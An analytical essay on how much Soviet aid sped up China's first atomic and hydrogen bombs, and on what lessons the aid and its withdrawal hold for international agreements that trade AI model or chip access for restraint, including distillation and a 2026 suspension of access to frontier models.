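*China Builds the Bomb*, by John Lewis and Xue Litai (1988), was long the standard history in English. Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025) covers 1955 to 1996 and uses Chinese sources that earlier historians had not analysed. Many of these did not exist when Lewis and Xue were writing. Retired weapons scientists and engineers began publishing their memories through local printers and online in the 1990s, as Xiaodon Liang explains in the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026).

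Liang writes that Zhang revises and expands the standard accounts, but the clearest revisions Liang describes concern later weapons. Zhang argues that China's second generation of warheads, which it began developing in the late 1970s, was more successful than outsiders believed. For the first bomb, the reviewers describe additions more than corrections. Zhao says Zhang builds on Lewis and Xue's engineering history by tracing how individual scientists, officers and politicians worked together. He considers this a particular strength of overseas Chinese scholars such as Zhang, because Western researchers often look only at technical specifications.

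The new memoirs add most to the early history in their accounts of the hydrogen bomb. Zhang wrote in 2024 that Western literature still contained very little on how China had developed it. Western writers generally date China's first hydrogen bomb test to June 1967, but Zhang, like many Chinese nuclear experts, counts a smaller test in December 1966 as the first.

The memoirs also have weaknesses. They were written decades later, often to honour a colleague, and most of the records that could confirm or contradict them are still secret.

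### The test of 16 October 1964

China's leaders had to decide whether to test the bomb as soon as it was ready. They had intelligence that the United States might attack China's nuclear plants, and a test would show how far the program had progressed before China had a usable weapon to deter an attack. In September 1964 Mao decided to go ahead. He reasoned that the bomb was for frightening others and might never be used, so it was better to reveal it early.

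China faced little diplomatic trouble. In another Wilson Center document, a Chinese leader said the following year that India had sought an international appeal to China not to test, but that its proposal had won only two votes.

Shortly before the test, Premier Zhou Enlai asked how likely the bomb was to go off too early, which would have weakened or ruined the explosion. Zhou Guangzhao's group, which had already studied the question, rechecked its work and told the premier that the risk was very small.

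The bomb exploded on a tower at Lop Nur, in the Xinjiang desert, at three in the afternoon on 16 October. Its force was equal to about 22,000 tons of TNT, similar to that of the first Soviet bomb and the one dropped on Nagasaki. Mao asked for confirmation three times. That evening Zhou announced the news to 3,000 people in the Great Hall of the People, and the government promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power two days earlier, and Zhou called the explosion a farewell firework for him.

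American specialists analyzed the debris and found that the bomb contained uranium. They had expected plutonium, so they had misjudged both the plant at Lanzhou and the bomb's designers.

The test came five years and three months after Lushan, well within Zhou's eight-year limit for building a stock of bombs, though China had so far exploded only one.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy than splitting heavy ones. Soviet experts had told Liu Jie nothing useful about hydrogen bombs, so China's hydrogen bomb is better evidence than its atomic bomb of what Chinese designers could do by themselves.

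In December 1960, before China had an atomic bomb, Liu and Qian Sanqiang set up a separate group at the Institute of Atomic Energy to study the hydrogen bomb without distracting the Ninth Institute. Yu Min, a physicist who had never studied abroad, joined a month later. The group grew to nearly 40 people and spent four years on the basic physics.

The Ninth Institute began its own work in 1963 with the one Soviet idea it had, the incomplete layer-cake model. After about a year, Peng's group concluded that the design could make an atomic bomb more powerful but could never lead to a true hydrogen bomb. In November 1964, Liu told Zhou Enlai that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years. Zhou replied that five was too many, and Mao thought even three was too slow. The institute went back to the layer-cake model in 1965 because the government was pressing for results and nobody had a better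 idea.

The theorists also looked for clues in the foreign press. They got permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* since 1945 and took them back to the institute by the jeepload. After months of reading, they had found only one sentence, which mentioned a "brilliant idea" of the American physicist Edward Teller but gave no hint of what it was. Wu and colleagues say that the search produced nothing useful.

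In January 1965 the ministry merged the two groups. That September Yu went to Shanghai with more than 50 colleagues to use a computer, which they kept running day and night for nearly 100 days. They were assigned to get a bigger explosion out of the layer-cake design. One day a programmer entered a wrong value, and the computer predicted an explosion of three megatons, equivalent to three million tons of TNT. The group was excited until someone found the mistake, but the false result gave them an idea of the conditions to look for.

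Yu had meanwhile come to think that no improvement to the layer cake would be enough. He worked out a different design, in which an atomic bomb sets off a separate fusion stage, and the first calculations supported it in early November. In December the ministry made his design its main project and kept a large layer-cake bomb as a reserve. Yu later said that this quick decision had spared the programme long delays, because the Cultural Revolution began a few months later.

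| Date | Device | Force | What China was testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 1966 | 596L | 220 kilotons | The layer-cake design |
| 28 December 1966 | 629 | 122 kilotons | Yu's principle, at deliberately reduced force |
| 17 June 1967 | 639 | 3.3 megatons | A full-scale hydrogen bomb |

The planners had meant to hold the last test in October 1967. They brought it forward when Peng guessed that France might test a hydrogen bomb that year. France did not do so until August 1968.

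China went from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other country, in 26 months if the December 1966 test counts and 32 if it does not. The comparison slightly overstates China's speed, because Chinese theorists had begun work on the hydrogen bomb in December 1960, nearly four years before the atomic test and six years before the December 1966 test. They also knew from the start that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the first American designers did not.

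The layer cake design was still partly useful. The May 1966 test let the designers check data on fusion fuel that they had taken from foreign publications, and in 1967 they reused parts of the reserve bomb, including its casing.

Zhang writes that China achieved all this without foreign help, and Wu and his colleagues agree. The evidence supports them on the principle of the bomb, but not on its materials. The theorists had only one Soviet design, which led nowhere, and Yu found the solution after they had given up hope of finding it in print. But the enriched uranium came from the Soviet machines at Lanzhou, and Soviet experts had helped to design the production line for fusion fuel at Baotou in 1958.

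## How much time did the aid save, and how much did its withdrawal cost?

Soviet nuclear aid probably brought China's first test forward by four to eight years, and its withdrawal probably delayed the test by one to two and a half years. Both estimates are rough, because they rest on guesses about what China would have done if Moscow had never helped, or if it had delivered everything it promised. Writers often confuse these two questions with each other, and with the question of how China would have fared if Moscow had stopped helping sooner. China's success after 1960 shows that the programme could continue without its Soviet engineers, but not that it could have succeeded without the machines they had come to install.

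### Where does the figure of 15 years come from?

The largest estimates of the time Soviet aid saved are also the hardest to trace. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that Soviet leaders and scientists repeatedly said their help had shortened the programme by at least 15 years, a claim it rejects. Cui and Wang give a figure of at least 10 to 15 years and cite two Russian books, one of which the diplomat Roland Timerbaev published in 1999.

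Timerbaev had used the figure a year earlier in an article in the PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol Digest №8 1998*. He credited it to "some Russian experts" without naming them, explaining their reasoning or citing a source. He introduced it while complaining that Chinese and American authors underestimated the Soviet role. The figure cannot be traced further back than this article, which appeared 34 years after the test. Taken literally, the claim means that without aid, China would have tested its first bomb in the mid-1970s at the earliest, some 20 years after Mao's decision.

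The bomb designer Evgeny Negin would have been a better witness on the number of years, but Timerbaev does not cite him for it. Timerbaev does quote Negin on his 1958 mission, when he was under orders to tell the Chinese "everything they needed to know to make a nuclear bomb". Negin recalled that his team also toured factories, told the Chinese what they lacked and suggested how to organise a nuclear industry. He made large claims about how much the Soviet side taught.

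Some of the Soviet specialists leaving in 1960 told their hosts that the withdrawal was a devastating blow and that China would not have a bomb even in 20 years. Cui and Wang take this from the memoirs of Song Renqiong, the Chinese minister in charge at the time. The 20-year figure was a forecast of China's progress after the recall, not an estimate of the time saved by the aid or lost through its withdrawal, and it was wrong by almost 16 years.

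Khrushchev judged China's progress more accurately. On 13 January 1964, the day before the Lanzhou plant delivered its first weapons-grade uranium, he said the Chinese were very close to making a bomb. On 3 October a visiting Japanese politician, Aiichiro Fujiyama, asked him whether China could carry out a nuclear test. Khrushchev said it could, and that it had probably built a bomb already. In Ichikawa's fuller version, Khrushchev explained that while the two countries were close, Chinese scientists had watched secret Soviet work, received equipment for making nuclear fuel and learned how to go about it.

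China tested its bomb 13 days later. (Shen and Xia say 20 days, because in this passage they misdate the test to 23 October.) Shen and Xia consider it significant that Khrushchev was so frank with a foreign politician. He may have enjoyed claiming some credit, but the admission was also awkward for a government campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons. His remarks are good evidence that he thought the aid had mattered, but he did not say how many years it had saved.

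### Could China have done it alone?

In the official Chinese history, as Ichikawa describes it, Soviet support was so incomplete that Chinese scientists had to develop the bomb themselves. Several Japanese historians have accepted this view. In 2025, Cui and Wang came to a similar conclusion, though they grant that Soviet equipment, designs and training gave China a foundation. They argue that Chinese scientists solved the decisive problems, so China relied on itself both in deciding to build the bomb and in developing it.

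This is a reasonable argument about who deserves the credit, but it is little help in estimating how much time the aid saved. A team can solve every hard problem in a half-built factory and still have saved years by having the factory. Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, gave the Soviets more credit than the official history does. According to Timerbaev, Nie's memoirs do not deny that Soviet help laid the basis of Chinese nuclear power. Shen and Xia also report that he considered the Soviet Union crucial in starting and speeding up the work, especially on missiles and the test site.

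Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements, because no other country would have given it this help. They are almost certainly right about the date, because Soviet machines produced all the enriched uranium in the first bomb and China had no other source of bomb material until several years later. But Shen and Xia do not suggest when China would have succeeded alone.

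A 2009 study by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng seems to contradict them. Cui and Wang cite it for the view that China could have built its first bomb on its own in 1964 or 1965. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* instead summarises the study as finding that China was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. This version is much easier to believe, since China already had most of an enrichment plant when they left. It also fits Liu and Liu's mixed verdict on the technology Moscow transferred. But it does not support the article's conclusion that the programme had never depended on Soviet aid.

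China's plutonium programme received few Soviet machines, so it is the best guide to how long China would have taken to build a bomb alone. Builders resumed work on the Jiuquan reactor in June 1962, and it achieved its first chain reaction in October 1966. A pilot plant for extracting the plutonium followed in September 1968. Zhang puts that plant's capacity at 60 kilograms a year, enough for ten Nagasaki-type bombs. If China had depended on plutonium, it could therefore have tested its first bomb in late 1968 or early 1969, about four years later than it did.

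This estimate needs correcting in both directions. China had stopped work on the reactor for 22 months to concentrate on Lanzhou, which it would not have done if plutonium had been its only route to a bomb. Without that pause, it might have had a plutonium bomb in 1967. But the reactor's builders started from Soviet plans and used uranium from mines that Soviet geologists had helped to find and equip, and many of them had trained at the Soviet research reactor near Beijing. Without this help, China would have had to build its own research reactor and train a generation of engineers on it before designing a large one, which could easily have taken another four or five years.

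Enriching uranium without Soviet help would hardly have been quicker. Even with thousands of Soviet machines at Lanzhou to learn from, China's own factory did not make satisfactory membranes until 1967.

The nuclear aid therefore more plausibly saved China four to eight years than 10 to 15. The higher Russian figure is easier to believe if it also covers Soviet help to the rest of Chinese industry. Mikhail Kapitsa, a Soviet diplomat and China specialist, counted more than 10,000 Soviet experts sent to China in the 1950s and 1960s, and about 12,000 Chinese engineers, workers and scientists who trained in the Soviet Union. Some 900 factories and research centres later contributed to the bomb. If Moscow had helped none of them, China might well have needed another ten years, but nobody has published a calculation of this.

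### What set the date of the test?

China designed the bomb and produced uranium in parallel until 1964, so knowing which it finished last helps in estimating how long the Soviet withdrawal delayed the program.

| Step | Date | Time before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary theoretical design | March 1963 | 19 months |
| Dry run of the device without uranium | 20 November 1963 | 11 months |
| First weapons-grade uranium | 14 January 1964 | 9 months |
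| First uranium core | May 1964 | 5 months |
| Whole Lanzhou plant in operation | July 1964 | 3 months |

The bomb's designers were ahead of the uranium plant at Lanzhou. They had a preliminary design ten months before the plant produced uranium they could use, and two months before it did, they had rehearsed with every part of the device except the uranium. With a complete Soviet model they might have finished a year or two sooner, but they would then have had to wait for the uranium.

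Still, the uranium plant determined only the earliest month in which China could have tested a bomb. China had a core in May but did not test the bomb until October. In those five months, workers made a spare core, assembled the device, took it to the desert and prepared the tower and the instruments. The test also had to wait for Mao, who did not decide to go ahead until September.

If the uranium would have arrived no sooner, the missing model delayed the test by at most five months, the time between the completion of the core and the test. The model might have saved some of that time. Timerbaev writes that the railway wagons also held manuals for the bomb's switchboards, accessories and test devices, which could have helped the teams preparing the test. Moscow eventually ordered everything in the wagons destroyed. But the test also depended on building the tower and on Mao's decision,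 and a Soviet manual could not have provided either, so the delay was probably only weeks.

Even if the bomb design had been ready in 1961, Lanzhou could not have delivered the uranium much sooner. Workers did not finish installing the machines until November 1962, and leaking pipes and missing components held the plant back more than a lack of deadlines did. An earlier design might still have led the leadership to press the plant sooner, since the managers of the bomb programme had proposed the 1964 deadline that prompted its faster start-up scheme.

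### If Moscow had kept its promises

In the letter of June 1959, Soviet leaders estimated that China was at least two years from producing its first fissile material, assuming Soviet experts stayed. On that estimate, Lanzhou could have delivered its first weapons-grade uranium as early as June 1961, two years and seven months before it did.

They had a motive for making the wait sound long, because they wanted to persuade China that it did not need the model yet. But there are stronger reasons to think the plant would have started later than June 1961. The builders did not finish the main building until December 1959, and the famine would have slowed them whether or not the Soviet engineers had stayed. The Soviet start-up scheme was also about half a year slower than the one the Chinese devised. Moscow might not have helped wholeheartedly, either. Cui and Wang report that in early 1959 the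 Soviet government informally advised its nuclear weapons experts in China to delay or drag out their work with Chinese colleagues.

With full Soviet help, China would therefore probably have tested a bomb between the spring of 1962 and the autumn of 1963. Most of the delay arose because Lanzhou lost its Soviet engineers and never received some of its equipment. The last Soviet supervisors of the installation left in July 1960, and their Chinese colleagues took another 28 months to complete it. They had to find leaks, order parts that had never arrived and teach themselves procedures that the Soviet engineers could have shown them. The recall may also have deprived the bomb designers of an adviser. Timerbaev mentions that B. N. Ledenev, who ran a department at the Soviet weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, was in China from 1958 to 1960, but does not describe his work there.

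The refusal to supply uranium hexafluoride mattered less than it seems. If the pilot facility near Beijing worked at a steady rate, it had about 15 tonnes of the gas ready by April 1963, when the Lanzhou plant started its first group of machines. That was more than twice the amount needed for a 15-kilogram core. If the Lanzhou plant had been ready in 1961, as Moscow's estimate implied, it would have had to wait for the gas.

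The withdrawal delayed a large arsenal for longer than it delayed the first explosion. Most of the Soviet-aided projects were unfinished when the experts left, but China did not need all of them for one uranium bomb. The plutonium complex was delayed much more. The agreements set 1959 or 1960 as the target for most projects, but the Jiuquan reactor did not reach its designed output until 1975. According to Shen and Xia, Chinese engineers often had to restart projects from scratch because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

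### If Moscow had stopped sooner

Ending the aid earlier would probably have done far more damage, because much of what China needed arrived late. Moscow had told Beijing that it would deliver the diffusion machines in 13 batches between September 1958 and the end of 1959. If Moscow had stopped all deliveries in June 1959, when it withheld the model bomb, China would have had about eight of the batches, assuming they came at regular intervals.

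A plant with only eight-thirteenths of its machines might have produced only weakly enriched uranium, which is of no use in a bomb, because the chain of machines would have been too short. To make weapons-grade uranium, Chinese engineers would have had to build the missing machines themselves or rearrange the ones they had, which would have meant a much lower output at best. They would also have missed most of their training, since their diffusion laboratory did not open until early 1960.

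The 14 months between the letter and the departure of the last experts therefore probably saved China several years. If Moscow had stopped helping before the accord of October 1957, China would have had trained physicists and an unfinished research reactor but no diffusion machines. It would have had to take the plutonium route, and its first test would have come in the late 1960s or later.

### Did waiting for Moscow waste time?

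*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* calls foreign aid a hindrance in the longer term, but its main example is weak. The example, taken from Liu and Liu, is that the Soviet Union never handed over the initial designs it had promised for China's research reactor. The official Chinese history, which is unlikely to favour Moscow, credits the Soviet side with the design. Soviet engineers may have kept some of the design papers, but the reactor was running by June 1958.

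The bomb programme offers better examples of lost time. The Ninth Institute's theorists did not begin their own research until early 1960, and then spent more than nine months on the faulty Soviet figure. If they had started on their own in 1958, they might have had a design by 1961 or 1962. But the design was not what held up the test, so the delay made little difference to the test date.

Waiting did more harm where it affected the uranium. Moscow's silence was one reason Nie and Song proposed postponing the enrichment plant in January 1957, but just two months later the government decided to keep it. Cui and Wang suggest a more deliberate kind of delay. They think Soviet leaders expected the bomb to take China a long time, and saw aid as a way to control the project's pace while keeping China militarily dependent. They infer this from Soviet policy before and after the accord, and admit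 that the archives do not reveal what Soviet leaders were thinking in 1957. However, the Soviet Union supplied an almost complete set of enrichment machines, which would have been a poor way to keep control.

Mao's campaign against supposed rightists and the later famine also delayed the nuclear programme. The campaign began in 1957 and fell heavily on scientists. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that 30 percent of Peking University's physics graduates were labelled rightists and exiled to the countryside when the programme was desperately short of physicists. An estimate that attributes every delay after 1960 to the Soviet withdrawal will therefore be too high.

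### Comparisons with other nuclear powers

China tested its first bomb nine years and nine months after Mao decided to build one. That looks slow compared with the four countries that had tested a bomb before it.

| Country | Decision | First test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3 years 9 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
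| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months |

The time from decision to first test depends heavily on what counts as the decision. Stalin gave the Soviet project the highest priority in August 1945, but a dedicated laboratory had been at work since early 1943, six and a half years before the first test. In France, the December 1954 meeting approved a secret programme, but the formal order to prepare a test came only in April 1958, less than two years before the explosion. Mao decided unusually early, when China had hardly any nuclear scientists and no reactor.

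The countries also started with very different advantages. The Soviet Union had spies in the American project, and British scientists had worked in it. The other four countries all had much more industry than China, and they used plutonium in their first tests, whereas China used uranium from a diffusion plant. One could argue from the table that aid was useless, because China received the most and took the longest, or that it was indispensable, because such a poor country succeeded at all. Five cases with so many differences are too few to separate the effect of foreign aid from everything else.

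The four years and two months between the recall and the test are even harder to compare. The Soviet Union took about as long, four years, from Stalin's order to its first test, but it started without the nearly complete enrichment plant that China had at the recall, which lacked only its last parts. China's record with the hydrogen bomb is slightly more informative. China moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than any of the other countries, which suggests that its designers were not the reason the first bomb took so long.

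### What Washington expected

American intelligence agencies had been trying to predict a Chinese bomb since before the recall. In May 1958, according to Shen and Xia, a joint National Intelligence Estimate predicted that the Soviet Union might station nuclear weapons in China by 1962, almost certainly under Soviet control. The estimate of December 1960, four months after the last Soviet experts had left, gave 1963 as the most likely year for a first Chinese test, within a range of 1962 to 1964. The forecast was good, but the analysts knew little about how the work was going.

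They had identified the Lanzhou plant in September 1959, when its construction was already well advanced. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Lanzhou Nuclear Fuel Complex*, by early 1963 they could see that builders had made substantial progress, but they could not tell whether this had happened before the Soviet withdrawal, gradually since then or mostly in the past year. So they could not judge how much harm the withdrawal had done.

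The analysts were right about much of what they observed. The cooling towers did not appear to be working in March 1963, and the plant started its first group of machines only in April. In June the analysts correctly judged that it was not fully operational. But they misjudged how much the building could hold. They measured it at about 580 by 46 metres and thought it had room for 1,800 compressor stages. They calculated that producing weapons-grade uranium would take about 4,000, so they expected China to put up a second building of similar size next door.

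The figure of 4,000 stages was sensible, since even an ideal plant needs about 3,600. But the measurements give a floor area of about 26,500 square metres, when the plant had 36,300. Correcting the area would raise the analysts' total only to about 2,500 stages, so they must also have overestimated the space each Soviet machine took up.

After ruling out Lanzhou, the analysts looked for plutonium, which all the earlier nuclear powers had used in their first tests. They believed they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou, where China actually had a fuel plant. The Federation's account still states that Moscow agreed in 1955 to build reactors at both Baotou and Lanzhou, although it notes that Lanzhou never had one. Reports like this would have led the analysts towards plutonium.

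Because of this error, forecasts in 1964 put China's first test too late. On 28 January, two weeks after Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Japanese prime minister, Hayato Ikeda, that a Chinese test within one to two years would not surprise Washington. Ikeda thought China still had "a long way" to go, according to The Japan Times' *Japan misread China's nuclear weapons potential* (2014). China carried out the test less than nine months later.

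By late August new satellite photographs had convinced the American agencies that Lop Nur was a test site and could be ready in about two months. They did not know where China would get the material for a bomb. They believed that the supposed reactor at Baotou had started no earlier than late 1963 and that a device would take at least 18 months from then. They thought a test would probably not come before the end of the year, but did not rule one out. By then China had already made its first uranium core, three months earlier. American intelligence did not realise that Lanzhou had been making weapons-grade uranium until specialists analysed the debris from the October explosion.

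## Which kinds of AI access leave a capability behind when they are withdrawn?

When the last Soviet nuclear specialists went home in 1960, China lost their advice and the deliveries still to come, but it kept the machines, the notes and its own trained staff. Several proposals for an international artificial intelligence (AI) agreement raise a similar question, because they would reward countries for joining with access to advanced models or to the computers that run them. A country that broke the agreement would lose this access, but that is a weak threat if it can keep most of what it gained.

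An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text and other data. The most capable models, known as frontier models, need months of training on many thousands of specialised chips, so few companies can build them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It argues that states with neither frontier models nor the chips to train them will have to choose between dependency and weakness.

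### Proposals to trade access for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries renounced nuclear weapons and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar treaty for chips. He also proposes a partnership in which the United States and its allies would buy a computing cluster together and train a frontier model on it. People in the participating countries could use the model over the internet from a central operator, or the partnership could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each country.

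The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research that contributes to frontier AI. It would also monitor or prohibit training runs above certain sizes, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). In return, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes. A state that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping neutralise its own clusters.

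Other writers treat access as one of several possible rewards. Scholefield and colleagues (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report proposals to attract states behind the AI frontier by sharing resources and technology with them. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, include making access conditional on adopting common safety rules as an option. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could let allies use unreleased frontier models under supervision if they acted domestically against the spread of weaponised AI. As long as the United States kept the weights, it could cut off access at any time.

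Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, discussed a more limited arrangement at their summit in France in June 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, they considered giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, told them that cooperation should include structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that excluded China.

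### What can a supplier take back?

Soviet aid consisted of supplies that China used up, equipment that lasted, documents and trained people. Each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Soviet aid | Nearest AI counterpart | What the supplier can stop | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumable supplies, such as reactor fuel | Hosted access to a model | All further use, at once | Earlier answers and anything made from them |
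| Durable equipment, such as diffusion machines | AI chips | New chips, repairs and software updates | Working chips, until they fail or become outdated |
| Documents, such as drawings and lecture notes | Downloadable weights | Newer versions and advice | A complete working model |
| Trained people | Staff and methods | Further teaching and visits | What people have learned |

With hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. They use a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software use the model. A supplier can cut off hosted access or rented computing power more abruptly than Moscow could cut off fuel, because the customer has no stock to draw on. Customers who lose hosted access keep the model's earlier answers, including any software it wrote for them, but can no longer use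 the model to fix that software.

AI chips are processors that perform the multiplications needed to train and run a model. Once a country has them in its own buildings, the supplier has little control over them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that built-in mechanisms for metering chips or switching them off remotely, which some international proposals depend on, do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. For now, a supplier that wants its chips back has to persuade the other country to return them. This is a weakness of MIRI's 12-month rule, because a government that has just left a treaty has little reason to help dismantle its own computers.

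A country that loses its chip supplier can use the chips it already has to train its own models for years, much as China used its Soviet diffusion machines to enrich uranium. But those chips wear out, and newer ones soon outperform them.

Downloadable weights are the hardest to take back. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model, adjust it by further training and make any number of copies at almost no cost. A government could promise to delete its copy, but nobody could confirm that it had no others. Weights are a finished product, whereas the recipients of Soviet documents still needed materials, factories and skill to make what the drawings showed. But a recipient learns little from weights about how to make the next model. China's bomb designers, by contrast, ended up with a good understanding of how to design a bomb, though they had no finished one.

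The choice between Belfield's two options therefore matters. Users would notice little difference between a model run by a central operator and one run by a licensed organisation in their own country. But the second option would put the weights on that country's territory, and its government could seize them on the day the partnership expelled it.

Trained staff may matter most in the long run. Engineers who have worked on a frontier model know how to prepare the data, how to keep thousands of chips working together and which promising ideas have already failed. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside experts, and no supplier can take it away. Hosted models can also teach, by explaining a training method, writing the code and finding the error when the code fails. But someone who lets the model do all the work may learn very little, and a country could use hosted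 AI for years without gaining many people who can build it.

### Training on a hosted model's answers

Hosted access can leave a capability behind because the customer can use the answers it has saved to train another model. In this process, called distillation, engineers send a strong model many questions, collect the answers and train a weaker model to produce similar ones, without ever seeing the strong model's weights.

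The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Its researchers used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them, a method called distillation. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a demanding American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 percent when the researchers trained it by trial and error instead of on R1's examples. They concluded that distillation was cheap and effective, but that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger starting models and more computing power.

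DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it could collect R1's full reasoning. Distillation is harder for outsiders because several American companies hide or shorten the reasoning of their hosted models and forbid customers to use the answers to train competitors. These rules are difficult to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which could pass for ordinary use.

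A country with authorised access would not need fraudulent accounts. If 50,000 civil servants each sent a model ten requests a day, they would reach 16 million requests in 32 days. Many of these exchanges would be of little use for training, but a government could mix in requests designed to produce training data, and the supplier would have trouble telling the two apart. The supplier could limit the number of requests or watch for suspicious patterns, but this would make the reward less valuable.

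Distillation still requires chips, engineers and a reasonably good model to start from. A country that has none of these would keep little after losing hosted access, while one that already has an AI industry could keep a great deal. The agreement also depends most on the restraint of this second kind of country.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Hosted access to AI can end quickly, as it did in June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, which are good at finding security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not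 reliably separate users by nationality. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern and that other companies' models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak.

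Foreign users had little warning. Early in June the European Union had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, and organisations in more than 15 countries had already been using Mythos to scan their systems. They kept any repairs made with its help but could no longer use it to look for new flaws. The interruption was too short to show how well they could manage without it.

The episode is better evidence of a supplier's reliability than of its leverage. No foreign government had broken an agreement, and none could have restored access by changing its behaviour. The same was true of China when Moscow sent its letter of June 1959. The law also gave little guidance. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the existing export rules as a poor fit for the order. The Biden administration had planned a control category for model weights, but its successor rescinded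 the rule in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

Allied politicians immediately spoke of an American "kill switch". Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug infrastructure they controlled (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). At the G7 summit, President Emmanuel Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down (Newsday, 2026). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the United States might gain leverage in the short term by acting alone, but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

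So far the evidence for Iwry's prediction is mostly speeches. The European Commission published its large plan for technological independence, which included tripling the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The Commission had not settled how to pay for the estimated €422 billion of investment, and under the proposed rules only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* found European researchers divided. Some wanted massive joint investment, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access to American AI through contracts and trade policy.

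### Rival suppliers and China's draft controls

In 1960 China had no one else to ask for an enrichment plant, whereas a country that loses access to an American model today can turn to a Chinese one. According to the German Marshall Fund's analysis, the best Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon but can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. China also quickly offered itself as an alternative. Five days after the American order, *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's top diplomat had called for a global organisation for AI cooperation.

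Access to Chinese AI could also become less dependable. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, government and critical infrastructure.

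The draft is strictest about technology that would leave Chinese control and most lenient about services that a Chinese company could later switch off. The ministry did not give this as its reason, and the exemption for hosted services also helps Chinese companies sell abroad. But a government that wanted to be able to withdraw access later would write much the same rules. China might go further, since AsiaOne also mentions talks between Chinese officials and technology companies about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

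Neither government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A country worried about losing access may therefore be safer with a local copy of a weaker model than with a contract for a stronger one.

### Did American chip controls slow China down?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls mostly block new equipment and leave China with the chips it already had, so they are a better guide to what happens when a country loses a supplier than when it loses access to a hosted service.

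There is good evidence that the controls on advanced chips have hurt Chinese AI companies. AsiaOne reports that the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. China also has 15 percent of the world's computing capacity, a small share for a country with so many AI researchers, though the controls are not the only possible reason.

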